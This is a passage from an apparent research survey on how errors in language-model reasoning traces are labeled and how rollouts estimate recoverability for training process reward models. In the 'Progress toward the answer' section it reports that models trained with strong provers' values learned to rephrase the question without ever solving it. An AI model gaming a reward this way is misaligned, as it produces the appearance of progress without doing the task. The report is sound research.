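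The three classes also don't match exactly whether later steps used the error. A continuation counts as propagation if its final answer is wrong, whether or not the altered step was the cause. Under the judge's instructions, a trace counts as bypass even if it follows the false step for a while, and so uses the error, before reaching the right answer through a second, compensating mistake.

On BBH, the program that extracted final answers sometimes picked up a stray letter and scored a right answer as wrong. In a random sample of 25 BBH continuations, human annotators found six cases of propagation, compared with eleven in the original labels. BBH still had the highest rate of the three tests, but the gap was smaller. All three models are small and date from 2024 or early 2025, so the link with difficulty will probably carry over to newer systems better than the rates will.

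### Ignored or silently corrected

Bypass and correction are much harder to distinguish from each other than either is from propagation. In one continuation, the altered step wrongly gives the value of not(True) as True. The model then evaluates "not(True) and False" as "False and False", which gives False. It uses the right value without commenting on the wrong one.

Under the judge prompt used for the table, computing with the right value is an implicit correction, so this case counts as a correction. Under a stricter prompt, the judge labels it a bypass. The human annotators also labeled it a bypass, because nothing in the text shows that the model engaged with the false claim.

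The final answer does not show whether the model relied on the altered step. "True and False" is also False, so the model would have given the same answer even if it had used that step.

This ambiguity affects a large share of the results. Jia and Mu had the judge relabel the 15,336 Gemma continuations outside the propagation class under four different prompts. The share labeled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The annotators read most of the sampled "corrections" as bypasses, which suggests the correction rates in the table are too high.

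Labeling is difficult partly because the labels are meant to capture what the model noticed, which the text may not show. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether models that answer correctly after corrupted reasoning discard it and solve the problem again. In one test, the model saw only the corrupted reasoning, without the question. In another, the prompt told it to refer back to that reasoning. Models still gave some right answers in both tests, especially larger models. Some apparent bypasses are therefore probably corrections that the text doesn't show, although a trace may restate enough of the question for the model to start over.

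A labeler can avoid this problem by checking only whether a later step used the wrong value. In the not(True) example, no later step did. Likewise, in the silent repair where step 2 gave 45 but step 3 added 50, the 45 went unused, whether or not the model detected the error.

### Root errors and their descendants

Later steps that use an error often produce further errors. Jiang and colleagues arrange the errors in a trace as family trees. A *root* error is not caused by any earlier error, and its *descendants* follow from it directly or through other errors.

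The trees are built by taking the errors in order of appearance. For each error, an LLM judge works backwards through the earlier ones and rates from 1 to 5 how directly each led to it. The first earlier error to score at least 4 becomes the parent. If none does, the error is a root.

Each error in a tree can have only one parent, so the trees simplify errors with more than one cause. For example, the total of 108 in step 3 comes from both the addition slip and the double count, but only one of them can be its parent.

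Qwen3-8B's first solutions to AIME 2025 problems contained an average of 6.9 error trees, each made up of an original error and any later errors that descended from it. The trees averaged 7.1 errors each, so about six in every seven errors were descendants. On GSM8K, solutions averaged 1.1 trees with 2.1 errors each, and about half of the errors were descendants. Counting wrong steps can therefore greatly overstate the number of separate mistakes, particularly on hard problems.

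Jiang and colleagues then tested the effect of correcting an error partway through a trace. In the first experiment, they corrected a descendant as soon as it appeared, left its parent alone, and let the model continue for 15 decoding steps. In 84.2% of cases, the uncorrected parent led to at least one new error, much as the double count makes the new total wrong in step 4 of the running example.

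In the second experiment, they waited until a small tree had formed, saved the model's state, and ran two continuations from that point, one with the root error corrected and one with it left in. Each figure in the table is the result with the correction divided by the result without it.

| Measure | With the root corrected |
|---|---|
| Errors per tree | 0.42 |
| Rate at which errors produced new ones | 0.35 |
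| Depth of the tree | 0.51 |

The count of errors per tree seems to include errors made before the continuations split. If so, the correction reduced new errors by more than the 58% calculated from the first row.

Both results support correcting the root error, but they don't measure how much better that is than correcting one of its descendants. The first experiment measured how often any new error appeared, while the second compared the sizes of whole trees. The first also lacks a comparison with traces in which nobody corrected anything. The paper gives no sample sizes for either experiment, and the results depend on the judge's assessment of which error caused which. The experiments also don't report whether the final answer became correct.

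### Faults that change nothing

Someone has to infer which steps of a written solution depend on which, but a program can record the dependencies in a computer workflow exactly. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) built such workflows in *CUA-Recovery* to test agents that operate desktop applications. Each workflow is a graph of operations, such as finding a record, comparing amounts or creating an event, with arrows showing how values pass from one operation to the next.

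Mutation tests of the checks changed one value at a time and reran the rest of the workflow. A change might move a date by a week, scale an amount or turn a yes into a no. A fault counted as caught if a later check failed or if the outputs or stored data differed from those of the correct run. Otherwise it counted as silent.

| Outcome | Faults | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by a check on a later operation | 4,711 | 26.4% |
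| Caught by the final check | 823 | 4.6% |
| Caught only by comparison with the correct run | 6,394 | 35.8% |
| Silent | 5,929 | 33.2% |
| Total | 17,857 | 100% |

The four counts add up to the reported total, so a third of the faults had no detectable effect on the result. Later steps may never have used some of the wrong values. They may have used others without any change in outcome, just as raising the price of the most expensive of three hotels doesn't change which one is cheapest. The test doesn't separate these two cases, so a later step may still have used an error that had no detectable effect.

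The silent share also depends on the checks. Many of the original checks tested only whether the values in a run agreed with each other, and values can agree even when all of them are wrong. Without a comparison with the correct run, the original checks caught no faults in the median workflow.

No agent took part in this test. The program carried out the remaining operations exactly as written, whatever value it received, and could not detect a wrong date or look it up again. The test therefore measures how much the result depends on a value, not whether an agent could recover from getting it wrong. An agent might easily correct a fault that would otherwise ruin the workflow.

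Hu and colleagues measured recovery by having six agents resume their own failed runs at various points after the error. No agent completed more than 25.5% of the tasks from any of these points, even with three attempts at each.

### Recording use and repair

For each error, a labeler should record whether a later step used it and whether a later step repaired it. The table shows both for the examples in this section.

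| Error | Used? | Repaired? |
|---|---|---|
| "Seven multiples of 3" | no | no |
| Addition slip | yes, at step 3 | yes, at step 4 |
| Double count, Solution A | yes, at step 4 | yes, at step 5 |
| Double count, Solution B | yes, at step 4 | no |
| not(True) is True | no | not explicitly |

A single "harmless" label would make the first three rows look the same, although the model left the first error uncorrected and had to fix the other two. The step numbers are also worth recording because they show how far an error spread before the model fixed it.

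As with repair, a labeler needs the complete trace to judge whether later steps rely on an error. In the failed agent runs that Hu and colleagues annotated, the median gap between an error and the first clear sign of it was 17 steps, so an error that looks unused partway through a trace may still be used later.

Steps that depend on an error need their own labels, because a model can correct the error without correcting them. For example, it might change 45 to 50 but leave the total at 108. Hu and colleagues often saw agents recognize an earlier error and then fix only some of its effects. On average, runs in which the agent recognized the error succeeded 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the others.

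## Recoverability as the solver's remaining chance of success

A labeler needs the complete trace to judge whether the model repaired an error or later steps relied on it. Partway through a trace, the labeler can still ask how likely the model is to reach the right answer from there.

The solver is the model that continues the trace. Let V(prefix) be the probability that the solver reaches the right answer when it continues from that prefix. In this sense, an error is recoverable to the degree that V stays high after it, and fatal if V is near zero. Papers also call V the success probability, potential or continuation value.

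V can rise as well as fall, unlike the survival probability S(t) in Conditional Reward Modeling. V before a step is the average of its possible values after that step, weighted by how likely each possible step is. If V were exactly zero, no continuation open to the solver would succeed, and the error would be permanent. But V is almost never exactly zero in an unfinished trace, because a language model gives a nonzero probability to almost any text, including a sentence that retracts everything before it. So calling an error in such a trace "fatal" nearly always means that V is below a threshold that someone has chosen.

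### Estimating V with rollouts

*Math-Shepherd*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), introduced a way to turn V into step labels without human annotators. The method requires a problem with a known answer and a written solution.

1. Cut the solution after step t and discard the rest.
2. Have the solver continue from this prefix K times, with random sampling, until it gives a final answer. Each continuation is a rollout.
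3. Count the rollouts that end in the right answer. Call the count c.
4. Compute the soft label, c/K, which estimates V.
5. Set the hard label to 1 if c is at least 1, and to 0 if every rollout failed.
6. Repeat for the next step.

With K = 8 and a 7-billion-parameter solver, the team labeled about 440,000 solutions to grade-school and competition problems. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and their PRM learned two labels, "has potential" and "no potential". This wording is accurate, since a hard label of 0 means only that no sampled rollout reached the right answer, but many later papers read the labels as "correct" and "incorrect".

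The table applies the procedure to the running example. The rollout counts are invented.

| Prefix ends after | Successes out of 8 (invented) | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| the problem itself | 7 | 0.88 | 1 |
| step 1, multiples of 3 | 7 | 0.88 | 1 |
| step 2, addition slip | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| step 3, double count | 3 | 0.38 | 1 |
| step 4, slip corrected, 113 | 1 | 0.13 | 1 |
| step 5, Solution A only | 8 | 1.00 | 1 |

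The first five rows are the same for Solutions A and B because the solutions' prefixes are the same. Unlike a "repaired" mark, V doesn't depend on the later steps of either solution, so it is a suitable target for a PRM.

In this example, the slip at step 2 lowers V only slightly because the solver usually rechecks the sum. V falls again at step 4, even though that step repairs the slip. By then the solver has checked its work and given an answer, so it is less likely to look for another mistake. A step can lower the chance of success even when it is partly or wholly correct.

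### Searching for the first failing prefix

Running rollouts after every step takes a lot of compute. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) use a binary search to reduce the number of prefixes to test, as part of a method they call OmegaPRM. They take a solution with a wrong final answer, cut it in the middle and run rollouts from there. If any rollout succeeds, they assume the first half is correct and search the second half. If none succeeds, they search the first half. They repeat this until the remaining piece is short enough to count as one step.

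A solution of M steps then needs about log₂ M tests instead of M. With 16 steps and eight rollouts per test, that is 32 rollouts instead of 128. In the paper's example, the soft label is 0.25 after step 4, 0.5 after step 6 and 0 after step 7, so the search marks step 7 as the first error.

With the same amount of computing, the method produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from testing every step. Binary search over 16 pieces reduces the work by only a factor of four, so most of the 75-fold gain presumably comes from storing the rollouts in a tree and searching them in turn.

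Luo and colleagues state that the search assumes no false positives or negatives. In particular, a rollout must succeed only when the prefix contains no error. A solver that corrects itself breaks this assumption. On Solution B, with the invented counts, the search would find six successes after step 2 and move to the second half. It would then find three successes after step 3, miss both errors, and mark step 4 as an error even though that step repairs one of them.

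The outcome also depends on luck. If the solver's true chance of success after step 3 were 0.1, all eight rollouts would fail 43% of the time, and the search would then mark the double count instead. To reduce such noise, Luo and colleagues filtered out problems that were too easy or too hard for the solver, but filtering by problem doesn't remove it.

### How K and the threshold move the line

If the rollouts are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds, and so that the hard label is 1, is

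1 − (1 − V)^K.

For V = 0.1 and K = 8, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 0.57. Two labelers running the same procedure on the same prefix with the same solver would therefore disagree about 49% of the time, with one calling the prefix recoverable and the other calling it fatal.

The next table gives the chance of a label of 1 for several values of V. The last column uses a stricter rule that requires at least half of the rollouts to succeed.

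| True V | K = 4, any success | K = 8, any success | K = 64, any success | K = 8, at least 4 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8% | 15% | 73% | under 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 34% | 57% | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 90% | nearly 100% | 11% |
| 0.50 | 94% | 99.6% | nearly 100% | 64% |

One can take the dividing line to be the V at which labels of 1 and 0 are equally likely. Under the usual rule, that line is at about 16% for four rollouts, 8% for eight and 1% for 64. More rollouts therefore make the hard label more lenient, whereas a larger sample normally gives a better estimate of the same quantity.

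Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they compared rollout labels with their own judgments of 160 steps from grade-school solutions. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter solver were 86% accurate with four rollouts but became less accurate as the number of rollouts grew, which the team attributed to false positives. Soft labels moved steadily closer to the human judgments over the same range.

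Raising the threshold labels more steps as wrong. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, labeled three million training examples with eight rollouts per step and trained PRMs with thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8. As the threshold rose, the PRMs got worse both at choosing among eight solutions and at finding first errors in ProcessBench. The researchers recommend counting a step as wrong only if every rollout fails.

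This is probably because V is low on hard problems even before the first mistake. If a solver gets a problem right 20% of the time, a threshold of one half will usually mark the first step as wrong, even if the step is good. The lenient rule avoids many of these false alarms, but it also accepts errors that the solver can sometimes overcome. The experiment shows which threshold trained the best PRM in this setup, but it doesn't show that an error with a 10% chance of recovery is harmless.

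### Sampling error in soft labels

A soft label has no dividing line, but it is imprecise when K is small. Its standard error is

√(V(1 − V)/K).

With V = 0.5 and K = 8, the standard error is about 0.18, so the estimate will often fall anywhere between 0.15 and 0.85. In the running example, the drop from three successes after step 3 to one after step 4 is barely larger than its standard error, and a second run could reverse it.

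*Advantage-Guided Gate* (2026), which estimates the value of reasoning steps in spatial problems with images, gives an error bound that holds for any V. With probability at least 1 − η, an estimate from K rollouts is off by at most √(ln(2/η)/(2K)). By this formula, it takes 185 rollouts to be 95% sure that an estimate is within 0.1 of V. The bound is conservative, but the error shrinks only with the square root of K, so halving it always takes four times as many rollouts.

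*MM-PRM* (2025), on mathematical problems with images, describes rollout labels as unstable because of high variance, especially on long chains of reasoning. However, the formula for the standard error does not include length, and with eight rollouts the error can't exceed 0.18. Long traces are probably harder to label because more of their prefixes have intermediate values of V and because they have more steps to mislabel.

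Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, tried to separate real falls in V from sampling noise. They ran 64 rollouts after every token and looked for sudden drops. If p is the estimate before a token and p′ the estimate after it, the token is a "cliff" if

p − p′ > 0.1 + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/64 + p′(1 − p′)/64).

The square root is the standard error of the difference, and 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 95% level. In one trace by a 4-billion-parameter model, V dropped from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at a later one. V recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic. Both drops pass the test with 64 rollouts. With eight, both would have failed, because the test would have required drops of 0.49 and 0.46.

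Neither cliff in that trace was at the arithmetic error, a miscalculated value of 443. V can fall at an earlier step that leads to a mistake, or after the mistake, so it does not reliably show exactly where an error is.

Of the 358 traces with at least one cliff, 32.4% still ended in the right answer. For traces that ended wrong, Ko and colleagues ran new rollouts from just before and just after the first cliff. With one model on grade-school problems, a single attempt succeeded 60% of the time from before the cliff and 23% from after it. With 64 attempts from after the cliff, between 67% and 100% of traces had at least one success, depending on the model and test. Hard labeling with K = 64 would therefore classify most of these prefixes as recoverable, even though V had just dropped sharply and the original traces went on to fail.

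The new rollouts matter because the team tests every token, so some drops will pass by chance. Even if V stayed at 0.5 for 300 tokens, the test would find nearly one false cliff on average. Rollouts that weren't used to find the cliff avoid this selection effect.

### Training on soft or hard labels

Researchers have not settled whether soft or hard labels are better for training a PRM. Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference. Luo and colleagues found that PRMs trained on soft labels were 70.1% accurate on a small test set of labeled steps, compared with 63.3% for those trained on hard labels.

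Zhang and colleagues at first saw little difference either. They then discarded every solution in which the rollouts and an LLM judge disagreed about where the error was, which halved the data, and hard labels performed much better. They argue that soft labels penalize many correct steps merely because the solver sometimes fails later. This is a drawback in a PRM meant to detect errors, but a PRM meant to predict success should give such steps lower labels. Whether a recoverable step should count as correct is a separate question from how to estimate V.

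The labels also affect how to combine the trained PRM's step scores. An estimate of V already takes account of all the steps so far, so multiplying the scores of successive steps counts the same mistake several times. With the invented soft labels, the product for Solution A would be about 0.03 even though its answer is right, while the score of its last step would be 1. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked better for choosing solutions with PRMs trained on rollout labels. For PRMs trained on labels from people or an LLM judge, the product or the minimum worked better.

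### Dependence on the solver

An error that one model usually corrects may cause another to fail. *Beyond the First Error* measured how much this affects hard labels. It took 1,000 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and labeled every step twice, once with rollouts from that model and once with rollouts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the same fine-tuning. The two solvers gave the same label to only 79% of the steps. Agreement fell as solutions grew longer, based on ten equal bins sorted by number of steps.

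Some of the disagreement must be sampling error, because two runs of a single solver would also disagree, almost half the time for prefixes with V near 0.1. The group doesn't report a repeat run with the same solver, so we can't tell how much of the 21% comes from the choice of solver and how much from chance. Either way, a developer who labels a dataset once with one solver gets labels that a second, equally reasonable run would often change.

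The dependence seems to carry over to PRMs trained on rollout labels. The same group trained one PRM on rollout labels and another on an LLM judge's labels for the same solutions, then used each to choose among 64 candidates on MATH500. The rollout-trained PRM was 2.6 points behind (76.0% against 78.6%) on candidates from the Qwen model, which had also supplied the rollouts, and 8.2 points behind (43.6% against 51.8%) on candidates from the Llama model.

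A stronger solver doesn't simply give better labels. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, compared the first error according to rollouts with the first error according to the human annotators of ProcessBench, using four solvers. They found mistakes in both directions:

- *Under-estimation*: the rollouts place the error too early, because the solver fails even from a correct prefix. This happened mostly on problems that the solver seldom gets right.
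- *Over-estimation*: the rollouts place the error too late, because the solver corrects the first mistake and fails only after more have accumulated. For the stronger solvers, this happened mostly on problems that they usually get right.

Replacing a weak solver with a strong one therefore reduces one kind of mistake and can increase the other. This may explain why Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, found little benefit from larger solvers. They compared hard labels from seven Qwen solvers with the human labels in PRM800K. Accuracy was 66.5% for both the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned mathematics models. For general-purpose models, it was 61.0% with 7 billion parameters and 63.1% with 32 billion. Wang and colleagues had found that larger solvers gave better labels, but they tested older models on grade-school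 problems, where failure from a correct prefix was probably the main risk.

Ding and colleagues correct for the solver's ability by dividing the soft label by the solver's success rate on the problem as a whole, with a maximum of 1:

adjusted label = min(V(prefix)/V(problem), 1).

Suppose a strong solver succeeds 90% of the time when starting from the problem and 45% of the time after an error, while a weak one succeeds 30% and 15% of the time. The raw labels are 0.45 and 0.15, but both adjusted labels are 0.5 because the error halved each solver's chance of success. The adjustment assumes that an error reduces every solver's chance of success by the same proportion. This assumption fails when one solver regularly checks its arithmetic and the other doesn't.

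### The cost of rollouts on long traces

*Beyond the First Error* labeled nearly one million steps with eight rollouts each for its comparison with an LLM judge. This took about 23,040 GPU-hours on A100s, or roughly 83 GPU-seconds per step.

The number of tokens needed for labeling grows faster than the length of the trace, because a longer trace has more prefixes to test and requires longer rollouts. In that group's data, traces averaged 2,339 tokens on grade-school problems and 12,908 on AIME 2024. If a rollout is about as long as the part of the trace it replaces, eight rollouts per step take about 65,000 tokens for an average grade-school trace and 1.3 million for an average AIME trace, which is about 20 times as many tokens for a trace 5.5 times as long.

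Testing every token takes even more compute. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 A100 hours for 1,610 traces, about two and a half hours per trace, even though they stopped the rollouts once their estimate of V had been zero for 20 tokens in a row. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, and they ran the Qwen models with long thinking mode off.

Ding and colleagues cut the computation to about 6% of the usual amount by testing only some solutions. If the solver usually gets a problem right, they accept solutions with right answers as correct and run rollouts only on the wrong ones. With a 1.5-billion-parameter solver, their full method raised a PRM's F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1. The saving comes partly from leaving out problems the solver usually fails, where labels are least reliable and long reasoning is most common. Accepting every solution with a right answer also misses errors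 that a model corrected before reaching the answer.

*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) estimates V with an adaptive search and trains its PRM on the soft labels. The paper treats labels near 0 or 1 as confident and labels near 0.5 as uncertain, so that the uncertain ones influence training less. This confuses uncertainty about whether the solver will succeed with uncertainty about V itself. An estimate of 0.5 from a thousand rollouts is precise, whereas a label of 0 from eight rollouts is compatible with a true V of 0.1 or more.

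Training a model to predict V from the text also saves computing, because only the training data needs rollouts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes systems that use such predictions to abandon unpromising prefixes during a search. It notes that learned scores generally can't guarantee that an abandoned prefix was hopeless. A predictor trained on few examples of late recovery could give low scores to prefixes from which a late recovery is still possible.

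*From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) looks for the same information in the numerical representations the solver computes as it writes. The training signal still comes from rollouts, with K for each candidate next token. The paper compares candidates only with others that follow the same prefix, because the difficulty of the problem affects the absolute values. This removes some of the variation that Ding and colleagues correct for by division, but it does not show whether the prefix was already close to hopeless.

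## Whether a recoverable error should still be labeled an error

In the running example, whose counts are invented, the solver still reaches 98 in six of eight rollouts after the addition slip at step 2. Rollout labeling therefore gives the step a 1, even though it wrongly gives 45 as the sum of the multiples of 5. Some researchers regard that 1 as a labeling mistake. Others accept that a label may depend on what happens next, but would rather record how much the slip lowered the solver's chance of reaching 98.

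### Correctness as a property of the step

Xie and colleagues take the first position. Their argument rests on three premises:

1. Whether a step is correct depends on the problem and the reasoning, not on which model continues from there.
2. A PRM should predict whether steps are correct.
3. The result of a rollout depends on the solver that writes it.

If y_t(π) is the label that step t receives when solver π writes the rollouts, the first two premises require that

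y_t(π₁) = y_t(π₂) for any two solvers π₁ and π₂.

Rollout labels often break this rule. Xie and colleagues call a label of 1 on a wrong step a false positive and a label of 0 on a right step a false negative. In their view, a rollout that succeeds by undoing a step is not evidence that the step was right. Zhang and colleagues, of the Qwen team, make the same distinction between a PRM, which evaluates the current step, and a value model, which predicts future success.

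The first premise is strongest up to the first error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also defines a PRM by correctness, but it labels only the position of the first error because the meaning of "correct" may become ambiguous after that. Under the prefix labels of Jia and colleagues, every step after an error is also labeled wrong, so step 5 of Solution A is wrong because of the error at step 2. Under the cessation rule, step 5 is correct. People who want validity labels therefore agree that step 2 is an error but can still disagree about step 5, which reaches 98.

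### Progress toward the answer

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reject the second premise. They don't claim that a slip is correct. They argue that step rewards exist to produce right final answers, and that a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to one. The reward should therefore measure how much a step changed the chance of success:

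A_t = V(prefix after step t) − V(prefix before step t).

Reinforcement learning researchers call this quantity the advantage. It differs from V because V also reflects how promising the solution already was. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with beam search, which keeps a few partial solutions, extends each in several ways and retains the highest-scoring results. In their example, one new step lowers its solution's chance of success by 0.05 and another raises a different solution's chance by 0.20. Ranking by V keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one because the harmful step started from a more promising partial solution.

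Over a whole trace, the advantages add up to the final V minus the initial V. For Solution A, the invented counts give 0 − 0.125 − 0.375 − 0.25 + 0.875 = 0.125, which is the final value of 1 minus the initial value of 0.875. So a model can't raise its total by making an error and then fixing it.

The choice of solver still matters. If Setlur and colleagues measured progress with the model they were training, the reward would add nothing to ordinary training on final answers. They use a separate solver, which they call a prover, and score each step by

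V(model in training) + α × A(prover),

where α sets the weight of progress. A very weak prover fails from every prefix and a very strong one succeeds from every prefix, so in both cases A is close to zero and good steps look the same as bad ones. When the team rewarded the V of strong provers instead, the models learned to rephrase the question and never solved it.

The model itself can serve as a convenient prover if it makes K attempts and a verifier picks the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability V and the verifier is perfect, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − V)^K, which is also the probability that K rollouts produce a hard label of 1. Four attempts worked best in search, better than two or 32. For a 27-billion-parameter model, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than the 27-billion-parameter one.

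On competition problems, search with these scores was over 8% more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an outcome reward model, and it needed between a fifth and two thirds of the compute. In reinforcement learning, the gain over rewarding only final answers was more than 7%. These are large gains, and the comparisons with outcome rewards and V support measuring progress instead of V. But none of the comparisons uses a PRM trained on human correctness labels, so they don't test the claim that some incorrect steps deserve credit.

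Later work on this side hasn't always adopted the difference. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as V itself, because a PRM must score a prefix before the rest of the solution exists. That is true, but it doesn't favor V over validity, since a reader can also check the addition at step 2 without seeing step 3.

### Relative progress as a test of correctness

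Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, use progress to decide whether a step is correct. They had noticed that many steps with some successful rollouts were nevertheless wrong, so a single success was too lenient a test. Their *relative progress estimate* is the ratio

P_t = V(prefix after step t) / V(prefix before step t),

and a step gets a 1 if P_t is at least 0.8. Once V reaches zero, they set it to zero for every later step, so the first-error rule applies from that point. Ding and colleagues also divide by a success rate, but theirs is the rate for the whole problem, whereas this one updates at every step.

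The table applies both measures of progress to the running example, with the invented rollout counts.

| Step | Correct? | V after the step | Difference A | Ratio P | Label at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Multiples of 3 | yes | 0.88 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2. Addition slip | no | 0.75 | −0.13 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 3. Double count | no | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4. Slip corrected, 113 | partly | 0.13 | −0.25 | 0.33 | 0 |
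| 5. 15 is in both sums, 98 | yes | 1.00 | +0.88 | 8.00 | 1 |

The ratio flags the double count, which the ordinary hard label misses, but it does not flag the slip. An error that the solver usually repairs does little to set it back, so no measure of progress can reliably distinguish such an error from a harmless step.

Zhao and colleagues trained PRMs on several versions of the labels and tested them on ProcessBench. The ordinary hard label gave an F1 of 73.2, and a threshold of 0.8 on the ratio gave 75.2. Thresholds from −0.1 to −0.5 on the difference gave between 74.1 and 74.3. Requiring the ratio to be at least 1 did worst, at 72.3. Sampling noise can explain that result, because when a sound step leaves V unchanged, the estimate after the step falls below the estimate before it about half the time. Even with a threshold of 0.8, about one such step in ten would fail if V were 0.5 and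 each prefix had 64 rollouts, the number they used for problems of medium difficulty.

### Discounting rollouts that undo the step

Xie and colleagues take a more direct route to a correctness label. They keep the rollouts but have an LLM judge read each successful one. The judge sets Reflect(rollout, t) to 1 if a later step explicitly corrects the content of step t, and to 0 otherwise. A rollout with Reflect = 1 then counts as a failure for step t, although its answer is right. With eight rollouts the new hard label is

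y_t = max over k of [right_k × (1 − Reflect(rollout k, t))],

where right_k is 1 if rollout k ends in the right answer. The step keeps its 1 only if at least one rollout succeeds without correcting it.

If all six successful rollouts after the addition slip recheck the sum and write 50, all six count as failures and step 2 gets a 0. If the successful rollouts after steps 3 and 4 also correct the totals of 108 and 113, the labels for Solution A become 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, the same as under the cessation rule.

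The team tested the labels against the human labels in PRM800K. The table gives F1 for a selection of solvers. The solvers and judges are all from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Solver writing the rollouts | Plain rollout labels | After relabeling, 7B judge | After relabeling, 14B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math model, 1.5B | 0.698 | 0.731 | 0.730 |
| Math model, 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.671 | 0.729 | 0.730 |
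| General model, 7B | 0.521 | 0.685 | 0.709 |
| General model, 32B | 0.549 | 0.680 | 0.634 |

Before relabeling, the 32-billion-parameter general model produced worse labels than a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. Xie and colleagues' account predicts this, because a solver that is good at recovering from errors hides more of them. Relabeling with the 7-billion-parameter judge also made the choice of solver matter less. Across all seven solvers, the gap between the best and worst F1 shrank from 0.177 to 0.051. The labels still depend on the solver to some extent, but they are much closer to the independence that the first premise requires.

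Relabeling can't correct the label of a sound step whose rollouts all failed, because there is no successful rollout to examine. To correct these false negatives, the team used the PRM's own scores. After a first round of training, the PRM scored every step again. Where its score differed from the label by more than a threshold, the team replaced the label with the score and started training again. The team lowered the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 over three rounds.

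The next table shows how the resulting PRMs performed. All three of Xie and colleagues' PRMs have 7 billion parameters and were trained on 128,000 solutions. The last column gives the average accuracy on four mathematics tests when each PRM chose among eight solutions generated by a 14-billion-parameter model.

| Method | ProcessBench, average F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PRM, plain rollout labels | 30.4 | 71.5 |
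| PRM, after relabeling | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| PRM, after relabeling and refinement | 57.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 76.1 |
| Majority vote | n/a | 75.8 |
| One solution, no selection | n/a | 72.7 |

(The separate accuracies printed for the relabeled PRM imply an average F1 of about 47, not 44.3, so the contribution of each stage is a little uncertain.)

F1 nearly doubled, which is strong evidence that training on the cleaner labels makes a PRM better at finding errors. The benefit for choosing solutions is much less clear. The final PRM beat a majority vote by 0.1 points here, 0.9 with solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.4 with those from a 32-billion one, but lost by 0.9 with a 3-billion one. For the 32-billion model, taking a single solution without any selection was better than all of these methods. The PRM with plain rollout labels may also have done worse because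 the team averaged the step scores, and PRMs of that kind usually do better with the last score alone. Xie and colleagues did not test their PRM as a reward in reinforcement learning.

They attribute the remaining gap with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B largely to the amount of training data, since by their count that model learned from about 1.5 million examples. This explanation is less convincing given that Zhao and colleagues reached an F1 of 60.0 with only 23,000 examples and no written reasoning before the verdict, though they started from a different base model.

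### Errors the filter leaves in and labels it gets wrong

The formal definition of Reflect covers only explicit corrections. A rollout that silently replaces 45 with 50, or starts over by listing the numbers, never explicitly corrects step 2, so its success still counts. A step with an unused error, such as "seven multiples of 3", keeps its label of 1 because every rollout can ignore the false statement and succeed. All of these labels are mistakes if correctness is a property of the step itself.

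Because a single success is enough for a hard label of 1, missing even one repair leaves the error labeled 1. If the judge had an independent 90% chance of catching each repair, it would catch all six after the addition slip with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%, so the slip would keep its label of 1 nearly half the time.

In practice, the judge probably catches more errors than the definition covers. Its instructions are to decide whether the current step is "actually correct" and to look in the rollout for corrections of an error, omission or misleading direction that began in that step. A judge with these instructions might well reject "seven multiples of 3" from the step alone. In that case, some of the improvement would come from an ordinary LLM judge checking the step, not from detecting repairs. The label comparison can't separate the two effects because it includes no judge that read only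 the steps up to t.

The filter also rejects sound steps. Xie and colleagues describe it as highly precise, but their own figures suggest otherwise. Relabeling can only turn a 1 into a 0, so the rise in F1 must reflect more wrong steps being caught. If e is the share of steps with the wrong label, the share of all steps that the labels correctly mark as wrong is

F1 × e / (2 × (1 − F1)).

For the 7-billion-parameter general solver and the judge of the same size, relabeling raised accuracy from 0.610 to 0.682. Together with the F1 scores, this implies that for every 100 steps, relabeling caught about 13 more wrong steps and newly rejected about six right ones, so nearly a third of the changes were mistakes. With the 14-billion-parameter judge, it caught about 14 more wrong steps and newly rejected about four right ones.

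Relabeling discards information even if the judge is perfect. After the slip, six rollouts succeeded by correcting it and two failed. After a hopeless error, all eight might fail. Relabeling gives both errors a 0, so the label doesn't distinguish a wrong step that the solver usually repairs from one that ruins the solution. A labeler could instead store three counts for each step: successes that keep the step, successes that correct it, and failures. For the slip these would be 0, 6 and 2. The procedure already produces the information needed for these counts, and storing them would separate evidence about the step from evidence about the solver's ability to recover.

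### Keeping only the labels on which two methods agree

Zhang and colleagues had dealt with the same noise a year earlier through *consensus filtering*, which keeps only the solutions where the rollouts and an LLM judge agree on the first error. Using a 72-billion-parameter judge, they kept about 40% of 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these solutions found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels. Zhao and colleagues also compared their relative progress labels with a judge's and discarded about 51% of their solutions.

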